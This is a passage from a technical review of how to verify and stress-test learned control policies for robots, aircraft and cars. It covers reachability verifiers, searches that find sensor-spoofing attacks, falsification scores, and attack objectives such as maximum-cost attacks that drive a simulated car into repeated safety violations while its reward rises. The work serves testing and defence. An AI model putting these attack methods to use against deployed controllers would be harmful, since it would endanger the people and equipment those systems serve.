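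The number of state variables doesn't determine the difficulty here either. The docking problem has only four, but its speed limit depends on distance through a nonlinear formula. Simulated runs looked stable, but the calculated range grew out of control. The cart problem has 25 times as many control steps as the airplane problem, and each step adds error to the bounds.

Splitting the box of starting states into pieces tightens the bounds but takes more computing time. For the quadrotor, the tool CROWN-Reach checked 1,024 pieces in 58 minutes. Another tool, CORA, took 33 seconds, while JuliaReach succeeded only when the range of each uncertain variable was shrunk to a hundredth of its original width.

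Training a controller on sets of states instead of single states can make it much faster to verify. The navigation benchmark has two controllers with the same architecture, one trained this way and one trained in the ordinary way. CORA took 2.3 seconds to verify the set-trained controller and 412 seconds to verify the ordinary one.

### Following every decision an attacker can cause

Checking a box of starting states is not enough against an attacker who falsifies readings at every step. A false reading matters only through the action it triggers, so if the policy chooses from a small set of actions, a tester can still list everything the attacker can achieve.

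One exact method builds a tree of states on this principle, beginning from a given starting state. At each state, a single-decision verifier calculates the smallest error in the state reading that would make the policy choose each action, and a simulator computes the next state. The method always extends the path whose largest error so far is smallest, and it stops when a path reaches an unsafe state. No attack from the same starting state can then succeed within the chosen number of steps with a smaller maximum error, apart from a small numerical tolerance.

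Researchers ran this search on four systems, which involved balancing a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), landing on the moon (Lunar Lander), avoiding another aircraft, and rejoining a flight formation. In one Cart Pole test with runs of 15 steps, the smallest noise that could cause a failure was 1.6% of each variable's range. Two heuristic attacks first succeeded at 13.2% and 14.7%. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning first succeeded at 1.65%, but it needed 2.5% to succeed in all 50 trials. A tester relying on either heuristic would have overestimated the policy's tolerance about eightfold.

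On Lunar Lander, many starting states led to a crash without any noise. For the formation task, the smallest successful noise was 7.1%.

The guarantee applies to one starting state at a time. To cover many, the researchers added an ordinary optimiser that chose where to start the tree. In the aircraft task, the optimiser settled on an attack needing 0.65% noise and missed one needing 0.63%. The difference is small, but the guarantee did not cover the search over starting states.

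Wu and colleagues apply a similar tree to simulated driving from images. One network estimates the positions of other cars, and a second uses these estimates to choose an action. For a given budget, their method computes a box that contains every position estimate an attacker could cause. It then bounds the value that the second network could assign to each action anywhere in that box, discards only the actions that can never have the highest value, and follows the rest in the tree.

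The method repeats this for a series of increasing budgets and returns the largest budget at which the tree contains no unsafe state. Loose bounds can add actions to the tree that no attacker could cause, so the returned budget may be too low but never too high. If the bounds are exact, it is too low by at most one step in the series.

The tests covered a three-lane highway, a two-way road and a motorway exit, with runs of 5, 10 and 15 steps. The method explored less than 5% of the full tree at 5 steps, less than 0.01% at 10 and less than 0.001% at 15. These percentages make the method look more efficient than it is, because the tests also capped the search at 500 nodes. With five actions, a full ten-step tree has about 12 million nodes, so 500 would be only 0.004% of it. However, the search rarely reached the cap, and the five-step figure is informative even with the cap.

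Policies trained in the ordinary way, or with a standard form of adversarial training, received no meaningful certified budget. The best balance of driving performance and certified safety came from training that penalised errors in both the chosen action and the estimated positions. As with the navigation controllers, a useful proof depended on how the developer trained the policy.

### A true bound that excludes nothing

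Some certificates come from a general theorem instead of a calculation on a particular network. They are very cheap, but they may be too weak to use. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, study policies that collect rewards while a separate cost records safety violations. They prove a limit on the total discounted cost when an attacker falsifies every reading:

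κ + 2LεC · [1/(1 − γ) + 4γLε/(1 − γ)²] · [p + γ/(1 − γ)]

Here κ is the cost limit that the policy meets without an attack, ε is the attacker's budget and γ is the discount factor. C is the highest cost of a single step, and p is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state in one step. L limits how fast the policy's action probabilities change as the reading changes.

If L = 1, ε = 0.05, γ = 0.99 and C = 1, then 2LεC is 0.1, the first bracket is 100 + 1,980 = 2,080, and the second is between 99 and 100, depending on p. The theorem's upper bound on the cost an attack can add is therefore between 20,592 and 20,800. But a policy that incurs the maximum cost at every step has a total discounted cost of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the bound, though correct, rules out no possible increase in cost.

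For a single false reading, the same work gives a limit of 2LεC · [p + γ/(1 − γ)], which is about 10 here and excludes most outcomes. Extending the limit to the whole run is a problem because the formula does not account for how the system recovers from a bad action, so it has to allow for errors that keep building up.

With L = 1, the added cost falls below 100 only when ε is below about 0.0025, and limiting it to 1 requires an ε of about 0.00005. Liu and colleagues call the bound tight because it shrinks to κ as ε or L approaches zero, but that is little help in judging the bound at budgets an attacker would use. Like Zhang and colleagues' limit on lost reward, the theorem is also of little use for deterministic policies, most of which have no finite L.

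### Guarantee, scale and assumptions

A black-box search needs only the ability to run the system and observe the result. Every proof needs more:

| Method | What the tester must have | What a proof covers |
|---|---|---|
| Single-decision verifier | Network weights | One decision, for every input in a box |
| Tree of decisions | Weights, a short list of actions, and a deterministic simulator that can start from any state | All false readings within the budget, from one start, for a fixed number of steps |
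| Closed-loop verifier | Weights and the equations of motion | Every start in a box, for a fixed number of steps |
| Smoothness theorem | Reliable values for L and p | A run of any length, often with no useful limit |

A developer usually has the weights of its own policy, but an accurate model of the environment is much harder to get, and a proof is only as reliable as that model. In the closed-loop competition, a small modelling choice changed the result for the single pendulum. Three tools modelled the controller as updating its action every 0.05 seconds and proved that the pendulum meets its requirement. The fourth, immrax, modelled the updates as continuous and found a run that fails.

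Tools can allow for an imperfect model by adding a bounded error to the equations. The competition's car model, for example, allows an error of at most 0.0001 in acceleration. A larger bound covers more of the real machine's behaviour, but it widens the calculated range and makes a proof harder to find.

Testers therefore have to trade the strength of the guarantee against the size of the system and the assumptions they are willing to make. Current closed-loop tools have not been shown to handle the walking robots that Xiong and colleagues attacked. The simulated Walker2d has 17 state variables and runs for up to 1,000 steps, compared with 12 variables and 50 steps for the quadrotor. For such robots, exact verification can fairly be called "intractable" with today's tools, whatever the worst-case theorems imply about trained networks.

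### Verifying something smaller

A developer can prove that a shield around the learned policy is safe, instead of verifying the policy itself. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the shield allows any action that keeps the next state between −1 and 1, and otherwise applies the original push, −clip(2x, −1, 1). From any state in this range, that push keeps the next state in the range. A system that starts there therefore never leaves, however large or badly trained the policy is. The developer can also retrain the policy without repeating the proof.

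The proof assumes that the shield reads the true state. Suppose the state is 0.9, an attacker changes the reading to 0.7, and the policy proposes a push of −0.4. The shield predicts a next state of 1.0 and accepts the action, but the true next state is 1.4. Even with the strongest push at each step after that, the state moves to 1.8 and then 2.6, which is unsafe. If readings can be wrong by up to 0.2, the shield should accept only predicted states between −0.6 and 0.6. This restores the guarantee but makes the shield intervene more often.

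For more complicated systems, Clement and colleagues use a second network to mark out the safe region. In the competition's safety-certificate benchmark, tools check such regions over the whole bounded state space rather than in a small box around one state. Three tools settled all 12 problems that Ladner and colleagues report, proving six certificates correct and finding errors in the other six. These systems have at most six state variables, and the proof still needs a model of their dynamics.

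Another option is to analyze a simpler policy in place of the original. One benchmark uses linear rules plus an error margin to approximate a 203,000-parameter network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. Nine tools solved all 60 problems, confirming the margin in 59 and finding a violation in one. A closed-loop verifier can then use the linear rules in place of the network wherever the margin holds. The images came from a generative model, so the proof covers only scenes that this model can produce.

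The same idea applies to language models. They are far too large for these tools, but a small verified classifier can screen messages before they reach the model. In the competition's text benchmark, the classifiers have one hidden layer of 128 units and screen for questions about whether the user is talking to a machine and for requests for medical advice. Two tools solved all 1,080 problems, and in 662 of them the classifier failed somewhere in the required region. Each region is a box around the numerical representations of one sentence and its generated paraphrases, so a proof does not cover rewordings that fall outside the box.

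## Turning safety into a number that a search can minimise

Xiong and colleagues assume a tester who can only run the system and observe it, and so cannot use a verifier. If each run yields only "safe" or "unsafe", a thousand safe runs don't show the tester where to look next. A numerical score can show that one safe run came closer to failure than another.

### How the safety reward works

Their score, the safety reward L, applies to any safety condition made of comparisons joined by "and" and "or":

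- The comparison a < b scores b − a, the margin by which it holds.
- "A and B" gets the lower of the two scores, because one failure is enough to break it.
- "A or B" gets the higher of the two, because it breaks only if both parts fail.
- A run gets the lowest score of any state in it.

An equality scores a fixed positive constant when it holds and 0 when it doesn't. Under these rules the score is positive exactly when the condition holds, so any starting state within the budget that scores 0 or less is an attack.

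In the one-dimensional example, a state is safe if −2 < x and x < 2. The two margins are x + 2 and 2 − x, and the lower of them is 2 − |x|. Three runs of five steps give:

| Start | Highest state reached | Safety reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.1 | Safe |
| 1.02 | 1.64 | 0.36 | Safe |
| 1.05 | 2.6 | −0.6 | Unsafe |

A yes-or-no test gives the same answer for starts of 0.9 and 1.02. The score is lower at 1.02 because that run came closer to the limit, so a search that moves towards lower scores raises the start and enters the attack set at 1.03125. Raising the start by 0.01 lowers the score by 0.01 when the start is below 1 and by 0.32 when it is above 1.

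The idea comes from temporal logic, a formal language for requirements about behaviour over time. Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas published a measure of this kind, called robustness, in 2009. In signal temporal logic, the robustness of an "always" requirement is the lowest margin over a period, and that of an "eventually" requirement is the highest. The safety reward is essentially the robustness of the requirement "always safe".

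Engineers use the term "falsification" for the search for an input with negative robustness. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives the example of a simulated car that must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. If the driver eases off the throttle after about 17 seconds, the speed peaks at 119.6 in those 20 seconds and the robustness is 0.4. If the driver keeps full throttle throughout, the speed reaches 120.2 and the robustness is −0.2.

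### Why the problem is as hard as before

Xiong and colleagues introduce the score as a way to find the attack set "tractably". But because the score is 0 or less for exactly the attacks, the states with such scores are the attack set. In the one-dimensional example, that is still the interval from 1.03125 to 1.1. (Scores based on the policy's reward, or on how much its action changes, lack this exact match.)

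Finding the lowest score is at least as hard as deciding whether an attack exists, because the sign of the lowest score gives the answer. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) uses this argument to prove that finding the worst perturbation of a ReLU network is NP-hard.

The search is feasible because Xiong and colleagues make a fixed number of runs and keep whatever attacks they find, instead of looking for all of them. Random testing with yes-or-no results would be just as feasible with the same number of runs. The score is used to guide the search, and if it guides the search towards attacks, the same number of runs finds more of them.

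With this smaller goal, the search also doesn't have to reach the minimum. In the example, the lowest score is −2.2, at a start of 1.1, but every start from 1.03125 upwards is an attack. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026), which runs a local optimiser on a learned model of the system, also notes that a solution can break the requirement without minimising the robustness.

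### A relaxation that is easy to solve

Sinha and colleagues do obtain an easy problem, but they have to change the question. They drop the cap on the size of the shift and charge the attacker for it instead. The attacker maximises

ℓ(z) − γc(z, z₀),

where ℓ(z) is the network's loss (a measure of its error) at the shifted input z, c is the cost of moving there from the original input z₀, and γ is the price per unit of cost.

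Suppose the original input is 0, the loss at input z is sin 3z, and the search maximises the loss minus a penalty of γz²/2. The loss alone has many peaks. Its upward curvature never exceeds 9, and the penalty reduces the curvature by γ everywhere, so for γ above 9 the penalised loss has a single peak that simple uphill steps will find. With γ = 10, the peak is at z ≈ 0.23, where the penalised loss is about 0.37.

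Within a fixed budget, the loss cannot exceed the height of the peak plus γ times the cost of the largest allowed shift. For a budget of 0.23 this limit is 0.64, which is the true worst loss. For a budget of 0.5 it is 1.62, which is useless because a sine never exceeds 1.

The approach therefore suits small attacks on smooth networks. It doesn't suit ReLU networks, which have corners where the curvature has no limit. Nor does it suit the box-shaped budgets of Xiong and colleagues, because a penalty on the largest single change doesn't add curvature in every direction. Even with smooth networks, the objective loses its single peak when γ is too low. In a test on handwritten digits, Sinha and colleagues found the required curvature for 98% of the training images at one value of γ, but at half that value more than 10% lacked it.

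### When the score gives no guidance

The system with ten copies of the one-dimensional example is safe as long as at least one copy is below 2, so its score at each step is the largest of the ten margins. The copy with the lowest state has the largest margin, and the copy that starts lowest stays lowest, so the system gets the same score as that copy would alone.

Raising the lowest coordinate lowers the score. From a random start, a search can try moving one coordinate at a time to 1.1 and keep only the changes that lower the score. It reaches an attack within 55 further runs, whereas trying random shifts takes about 44 million runs on average.

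The same search fails if it starts from the unshifted state, where all ten copies are at 0.9 and the score is 1.1. Moving any one copy to 1.1 leaves the score unchanged, because the other nine are still at 0.9, and lowering a copy makes the score worse. No change to a single coordinate improves the score, so the search stops, although moving all ten together would succeed at once. *Study of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Metrics for Robotic Tasks Optimization* (2021) compares six ways of computing robustness and lists this insensitivity to partial progress as a property of the standard one.

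Mixed units can hide a margin in the same way. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019) call this the scale problem in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*. Their example is the rule that a car must be going faster than 20 whenever its engine turns at more than 4,000 revolutions per minute (rpm). The score is the larger of 4,000 − rpm and speed − 20. At 3,000 rpm and a speed of 30, the two margins are 1,000 and 10, so a change in speed has no effect on the score. Measuring the engine in revolutions per hour would make the first margin 60 times larger.

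The limits that Xiong and colleagues list for their F16 jet have this problem too. The altitude must stay between 0 and 45,000 feet, and the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) between −0.1745 and 0.7854 radians. The safety reward is the smallest margin, and the margin for the angle cannot exceed 0.48. With the limits as listed, the jet's height above the ground therefore cannot affect the reward until the jet is within 0.48 feet, or about 15 centimetres, of the ground.

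Some safety conditions have no margin to measure. HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, is unsafe if certain joints touch the ground or if it pitches too far. A joint either touches or doesn't, so that part of the score stays constant until contact.

A score can even lead a search away from failures. *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans* (Lidén Eddeland, Smallbone and colleagues, 2019) describes a system with two inputs between 0 and 1 that fails only when both reach a threshold. Everywhere else, the score rises with the inputs. With a threshold of 0.95, for instance, the score is 4 when both inputs are 0 and 14.44 when both are 0.9. A search that follows falling scores therefore ends up with both inputs at 0, far from the failures, and random testing did better.

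### Repairing the score

The simplest fix for mixed units is to divide each margin by the width of its allowed range. The F16's starting altitude of about 3,400 feet then gives a margin of 0.08 and its angle of attack gives 0.19, so altitude affects the score from the start. No score changes sign, so the attack set stays the same.

*Learning Model Checking and the Kernel Trick for Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) passes each margin through the function tanh, which maps every number to a value between −1 and 1 and keeps its sign. This reduces the influence of extreme values but can create new flat stretches. In the car example, margins of 10 and 1,000 would both become almost exactly 1.

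Zhang and colleagues work on one part of the requirement at a time instead of combining the margins. Their method chooses the part with a bandit algorithm, which balances trying each option against repeating the one that has worked best. Changing the units made almost no difference to its performance. *Constrained Optimization for Hybrid System Falsification and Application to Conjunctive Synthesis* (2020) addresses the scale problem with constrained optimisation.

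The tie between the ten copies needs a different fix. Lidén Eddeland and colleagues test an additive score, in which "or" adds up the margins of the parts that hold. At the tied start the ten margins add up to 11, and moving one copy to 1.1 lowers the total to 10.8. Moving each of the other copies lowers the total too, and the search reaches an attack after ten moves.

For "and", the additive score combines margins x and y into 1/(1/x + 1/y), the formula for electrical resistors in parallel. It treats "always" in the same way, as a long chain of "and"s over time. The effect on three short runs, each with three moments, is:

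| Margins at the three moments | Lowest margin | Additive score |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 1, 3, 1 | 1 | 0.43 |
| 30, 30, 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.76 |

Unlike the minimum, the additive score reflects the second near miss in the middle row. But it ranks the last run as the safest of the three, even though that run came closest to failing.

Lidén Eddeland and colleagues compared the additive and ordinary scores with a constant one that shows only whether a run passed. On a car-transmission benchmark, the additive score was clearly better for four requirements and the ordinary one for two. For several requirements across their tests, the constant score did as well as one of the others. They criticise earlier work for leaving out this baseline, because without it a tester can't know whether the score helped. They still consider the approach useful, and Volvo now runs falsification continuously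 on two vehicle models with 94 requirements between them.

The minimum and maximum functions also have corners, which hamper gradient-based optimisers. A common smooth substitute for the minimum is a weighted average in which each margin *a* has weight e^(−τ*a*), so that low margins count most. According to *STLCG++* (2025), developers often raise τ during the search, which brings the average closer to the true minimum.

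With such substitutes, the sign of the score may no longer show whether a run was safe, as Varnai (2020) points out in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*. With margins of −0.1 and 2 and τ = 1, the weighted average is 0.13, a positive score for a run that failed. At τ = 10 it is −0.1, the correct value. *Smooth Robustness Measures for Symbolic Control Via Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) derives a bound on the error, which is 0.23 for these margins at τ = 1. A tester can avoid false verdicts by using the smooth score to choose runs and the exact score to judge them.

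### Choosing the next run

Xiong and colleagues search with Bayesian optimisation, a method for functions that are expensive to evaluate. It works as follows:

1. Run the policy from a few random starts and record the scores.
2. Fit a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, that predicts the score of every other start and gives an uncertainty for each prediction.
3. Pick the start that looks most promising according to an acquisition function.
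4. Run the policy from there, add the result to the data and return to step 2.

Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2022), in *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, give the formula for the prediction at a new start s:

m(s) = k(s)(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

Here y lists the scores so far, k(s) contains the assumed correlations between s and the earlier starts, K contains those among the earlier starts, I is the identity matrix and σ² is the variance of the noise. Xiong and colleagues use expected improvement as the acquisition function, meaning the average amount by which a new score would fall below the lowest so far, with any higher score counted as zero improvement.

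Suppose the first run in the one-dimensional example starts at 0.9 and scores 1.1. Let the model initially predict 0 everywhere with a standard deviation of 1, and let the correlation between two starts be 0.61 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.14 at 0.2. For a start at 0.92, the model predicts 1.08 with a standard deviation of 0.20, so the expected improvement is only 0.09. For a start at 1.1, it predicts 0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.99, so the expected improvement is about 1. A start at 0.7 has the same expected improvement because it is also 0.2 away from 0.9. If the search tries 0.7 next, it scores 1.3, then tries 1.1 and finds an attack on the third run, while random draws would need about six runs.

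The model relies on the score changing smoothly, but taking minima and maxima creates kinks, such as the one at a start of 1 in the example. In *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2024) warn that Bayesian optimisation can perform much worse on requirements with several parts. One solution, from Ghosh and colleagues (2018), is to fit a separate model to each part.

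The gain over random testing can be small. On a pole-balancing task, Shahrooei and colleagues recorded the lowest robustness each method reached in 25 rounds, which averaged −0.0994 for Bayesian optimisation and −0.0980 for random search. Their own variant, which replaces some of the computationally intensive simulations with faster, less accurate ones, reached −0.1023.

Bayesian optimisation also works poorly with many variables. For the simulated Humanoid robot, Xiong and colleagues first attacked all the features and trained a random forest (a collection of decision trees) to separate the safe runs from the unsafe ones. They then repeated the attack on only the nine features that the forest relied on most. This makes the search easier but reduces the set of attacks it can find. Because the forest learns only from the failures of the first round, it may discard a feature that matters for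 attacks that round missed.

### What the 2020 search found

For every state along a trajectory, Xiong and colleagues made 10 random runs and 30 guided ones. A trajectory of 1,000 steps therefore took 40,000 runs, the same number as the random test they used for comparison. All 20 policies failed at a higher rate under the search than under random testing, though the gap varied widely. The table shows six of these policies. Its last two columns cover the shield, which consists of the detector and the second policy.

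| Policy (robot and training method) | Failures, random runs | Failures, guided search | Attacks the shield prevented | Fewer unsafe states in a new search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TRPO | 1.71% | 1.97% | 97.9% | 48.16% |
| Humanoid, PPO | 0.38% | 2.00% | 91.9% | 22.93% |
| HalfCheetah, ACKTR | 0.90% | 14.54% | 92.8% | 65.23% |
| Ant, A2C | 0.17% | 1.26% | 82.6% | 66.20% |
| F16, PPO | 0.01% | 2.60% | 96.4% | 96.69% |
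| Pendulum, DDPG | 0.03% | 8.72% | 100% | 100% |

The 260-fold improvement on the F16 is a rough estimate, because 0.01% of 40,000 random runs is only about four failures. The true factor could be much higher or lower. A quarter of the search's runs were random, so its guided runs failed more often than the table's overall rate. For the HalfCheetah policy, about 19% of the guided runs must have failed if the random ones failed at the usual rate.

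These rates measure what share of the search's runs produced failures, not how much of the attack set the search found. In the one-dimensional example, a search that settles near 1.1 could produce a failure in almost every run without ever trying the mirror-image attacks near −1.1. Minimising the score also moves the runs towards the most severe failures and away from the edge of the set at 1.03125, where examples are most useful to a detector.

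Xiong and colleagues also tested the attacks found for one policy on other policies for the same robot. On Hopper, a one-legged jumper, 98% of the states that broke the PPO policy also broke the A2C policy, but only 13% of the states that broke the A2C policy also broke the PPO policy. Most of the A2C attacks were therefore of a different kind from the PPO attacks. Some of the PPO attacks that broke the A2C policy may lie too far from that policy's own path to count as attacks within its budget.

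### Training the shield on the results

The same runs supplied the training data for the detector. In a safe run, Xiong and colleagues labelled every state safe, and in a failed run they labelled every state after the shift unsafe. They then trained the second policy by reinforcement learning. This policy earned 1 point whenever the detector classed the state as safe, plus the safety reward, which had also guided the attack.

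The shield prevented between 82.6% and 100% of the failures when the team attacked the original policies again. When the team ran a new search against the shielded policies, it found between 22.93% and 100% fewer unsafe states than before. The reduction was smallest for Humanoid, where the shield prevented 91.9% of the attacks on the original policy but the new search still found 77% as many unsafe states as before. The new search was a harder test because it could exploit weaknesses in the shield itself, and the detector had learned only from attacks on the unshielded policy.

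The shield changed the robots' average performance by only 5.78%. Making the detector more cautious did not always improve safety. On Ant, more interventions prevented more failures but greatly reduced performance. On Hopper and Humanoid, too many interventions could make the robot less safe. The second policy had learned to return the robot to states that the original policy could handle, and was not necessarily safe when running for long on its own.

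### Falsification in 2025 and 2026

Newer tools get more out of each simulation. The 2025 ARCH-COMP falsification competition compared tools by how often they broke a requirement and how many simulations they needed. The tool FReaK had the best competition result on 20 of the 21 requirements that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues examine. FReaK learns an approximate linear model of the system from earlier runs and computes which states the model can reach. The model is simple enough that FReaK can solve exactly for the input with the lowest robustness, and it then checks the answer by running the real system.

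*Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) describes a search that uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to propose test scenarios. A second model, trained on the scores so far, steers the proposals towards failure. The search stops at the first negative score or when the simulation budget runs out.

An ordinary search that finds nothing gives the tester little useful information. *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking* (Waga, 2020) therefore uses the runs to build a simplified model of the system that later searches can reuse for other requirements. Elimelech and colleagues' method doesn't need a score. It changes the test environment piece by piece, re-simulates only the affected part of the run and explores the possibilities with algorithms from robot motion planning.

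Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues let a language model choose the next run. The prompt contains the requirement, the names of the inputs and outputs, and the scores of up to ten recent runs. With OpenAI's small gpt-5-mini model, the method matched or beat the best competition tool on 14 of the 21 requirements, although it had at most 100 simulations per attempt and the competition tools had 1,500. On six requirements, the first simulation succeeded in all ten attempts.

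No score existed before that first simulation, so the score could not have guided the choice. For the speed limit of 120, an open-weight model given the same task reasoned that full throttle and no braking would produce the highest speed. The even smaller gpt-5-nano needed 25.2 simulations on average to break the speed limit when it had only numbered inputs and scores, compared with 1.4 when it also had the names and the requirement.

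The language model did worse where the score was flat or the names gave little help. It failed to break either of two requirements about gear changes, where the score moves only between fixed levels, while FReaK broke both in fewer than ten simulations on average. On one requirement for a neural-network controller, gpt-5-mini succeeded in only one of ten attempts, while random sampling succeeded in all ten, after an average of 38.6 simulations.

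## When the surrogate rewards the wrong attack

Most research on observation attacks uses surrogates whose sign, unlike that of Xiong and colleagues' safety reward, does not show whether a run was unsafe. Some measure how much an attack changes the policy's action or lowers its reward, but both can change greatly without the policy coming near an unsafe state. Others measure harm, but the search for the most harmful attack often stops at a much weaker one.

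### Four objectives

At each step, the attacker shows the policy π a false state ŝ from the allowed set B(s) in place of the true state s. Three of the four common objectives use a critic, a learned estimate of what follows an action a in a state s. Q_r(s, a) estimates the future reward and Q_c(s, a) the future cost, where cost counts safety violations. Writing E for the average over the actions that the policy may take when shown ŝ, the objectives are:

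- Maximum action difference (MAD): maximise KL(π(·|ŝ) ‖ π(·|s))
- Lowest reward: minimise E[Q_r(s, a)]
- Maximum cost (MC): maximise E[Q_c(s, a)]
- Maximum reward (MR): maximise E[Q_r(s, a)]

MAD comes from Zhang and colleagues, while Liu and colleagues proposed MC and MR.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Many robot policies draw each action from a bell curve whose width σ does not depend on the state. If a false reading moves the centre of the curve by Δ, the divergence is Δ²/(2σ²). Squaring removes the sign, so MAD scores a shift towards danger the same as an equal shift away from it.

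Suppose a car is travelling at 9.5 metres per second under a limit of 10, and its policy would hold that speed. False readings within the budget can bring it to any speed from 6.5 to 10.5. The reward for the next second is the distance covered, and the cost is 1 if the car is over the limit.

| Next speed | Change in action | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | 3 | 6.5 | 0 |
| 9.5 (no attack) | 0 | 9.5 | 0 |
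| 10.5 | 1 | 10.5 | 1 |

An attacker who uses MAD or aims for the lowest reward makes the car brake, which keeps it safe. MC and MR both make it speed. MR works here because the car earns reward by going faster, which also breaks the speed limit.

### Approximating the maximum

When the policy and the critic are both neural networks, an optimiser can calculate how a small change in the false reading would change the critic's estimate, then adjust the reading step by step within the budget. Liu and colleagues' version takes less than 10 milliseconds per decision. The result may be only a local maximum, and an inaccurate critic can make it a poor attack.

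The alternative is to train an adversary by reinforcement learning, which is possible because attacking a fixed policy is itself a decision process. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* uses this method, known as SA-RL, to minimise the policy's reward. The adversary doesn't need the policy's weights, and it can plan several steps ahead. The paper puts "optimal" in quotation marks when describing the trained attack, because a neural network only approximates the best adversary.

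Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, divide the work so that the adversary no longer has to learn a false value for every state variable. In their method, PA-AD, a "director" trained by reinforcement learning chooses only the direction d in which the policy's behaviour should change. An ordinary optimiser then solves

maximise ‖π(ŝ) − π(s)‖ over ŝ in B(s), with π(ŝ) − π(s) pointing in direction d.

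Here π(s) is the list of action probabilities in state s. For robots with continuous actions, the director chooses a target action instead, and the optimiser brings the policy's action as close to it as the budget allows. PA-AD therefore resembles MAD with a learned choice of direction. In the car example, a director rewarded for causing violations would learn to choose actions that increase speed.

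The division helps most when the policy takes images as input. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, while each image has thousands of pixels. On Boxing, a policy that scored 96 without an attack scored 94 under SA-RL and 19 under PA-AD, with both attacks trained for the same number of steps. However, PA-AD needs access to the policy's weights. Sun and colleagues prove that the best possible director produces the best possible attack, but the proof assumes that both the director's learning problem and the optimiser's problem are solved exactly.

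Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, ran these attacks on the same undefended policies for four simulated robots. The table shows the average reward:

| Robot | No attack | Random noise | Critic | MAD | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 2,923 | 2,035 | 1,763 | 79 | 823 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 4,628 | 4,584 | 4,507 | 719 | 336 |
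| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | 4,463 | 3,281 | 918 | −213 | −69 |
| Ant | 5,381 | 5,329 | 4,696 | 1,768 | −1,398 | −3,107 |

A tester who used only MAD would conclude that an attacker can reduce the Walker2d reward by only 3%, but PA-AD reduces it by 93%. Neither trained attack is always stronger, so the lowest reward in a table row is only an upper limit on the reward under the worst attack.

All the attacks in this table try to lower reward. A better method gets closer to the lowest possible reward, but that reward may still be a poor guide to safety.

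### Six robot tasks

Liu and colleagues tested whether attacks that lower reward also cause safety violations. They trained a simulated car, drone and four-legged ant on two tasks. In the Run task, the robot earns reward for moving fast between two boundaries and incurs a cost when it crosses one or exceeds a speed limit. In the Circle task, it earns reward for following a circle but incurs a cost when it leaves a safe strip narrower than the circle. The training method, PPO-Lagrangian, raises the penalty for violations whenever the average cost exceeds a limit, here 5 per episode.

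The attacker could change each observed value by at most 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the other robots. Each figure below is the average cost of the undefended policies over five training seeds with 50 episodes each. "Adaptive MAD", a variant that Liu and colleagues designed as a stronger baseline, attacks only in the tenth of states with the highest predicted cost.

| Task | No attack | Random noise | MAD | Adaptive MAD | MC | MR |
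|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.16 | 16.66 | 0.04 | 3.70 | 184.04 | 184.08 |
| Drone-Run | 0.00 | 20.53 | 48.30 | 1.76 | 79.00 | 78.82 |
| Ant-Run | 1.30 | 2.24 | 7.13 | 2.53 | 65.56 | 120.68 |
| Car-Circle | 1.32 | 29.56 | 4.91 | 21.85 | 38.56 | 89.23 |
| Drone-Circle | 4.55 | 14.26 | 42.04 | 29.04 | 24.14 | 20.01 |
| Ant-Circle | 4.47 | 4.86 | 4.90 | 5.26 | 67.43 | 80.59 |

On Car-Run, MAD lowered the reward from 561 to 501 but also lowered the cost. Liu and colleagues explain that losing reward may keep a robot away from dangerous regions. Random noise, which has no objective, caused about 400 times as much cost as MAD. MC and MR caused a cost of about 184 in a 200-step run, or nearly one violation per step. MR also raised the reward to 625, so an operator who monitored only the car's progress would have seen an improvement.

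Attacks that directly minimised reward were no more dangerous. On the four tasks for which Liu and colleagues report results, these attacks lowered the undefended policies' reward by 65 to 180 points but never raised their cost.

In Liu and colleagues' results, adaptive MAD caused less cost than the original MAD on Drone-Run, Ant-Run and Drone-Circle, although they call it more effective. Adaptive MAD attacks only in risky states, which leaves the robot undisturbed most of the time and doesn't ensure that the change in action goes in a harmful direction. The original MAD caused the highest cost of all the attacks on Drone-Circle, so it isn't reliably weak.

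### Tempting policies

MR succeeds partly because of how Liu and colleagues define the problem. They call a policy "tempting" if it earns more reward than the best policy that respects the cost limit. A tempting policy must break the limit, because no policy that respects it can earn more than the best one that does. So if an attack makes the best safe policy earn more reward, that policy breaks the limit under attack.

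When a tempting policy exists and policies can be mixed at random, the best safe policy also uses its entire cost allowance, so any attack that adds cost pushes it over the limit. Suppose the limit is 5, a safe policy earns a reward of 500 at a cost of 1, and a tempting policy earns 600 at a cost of 21. Using the tempting policy in a random fifth of runs and the safe policy in the rest gives an average cost of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 21 = 5 and an average reward of 520. This mixture meets the limit and earns more than the safe policy alone, so the safe policy, which left some of its allowance unused, was not the best available.

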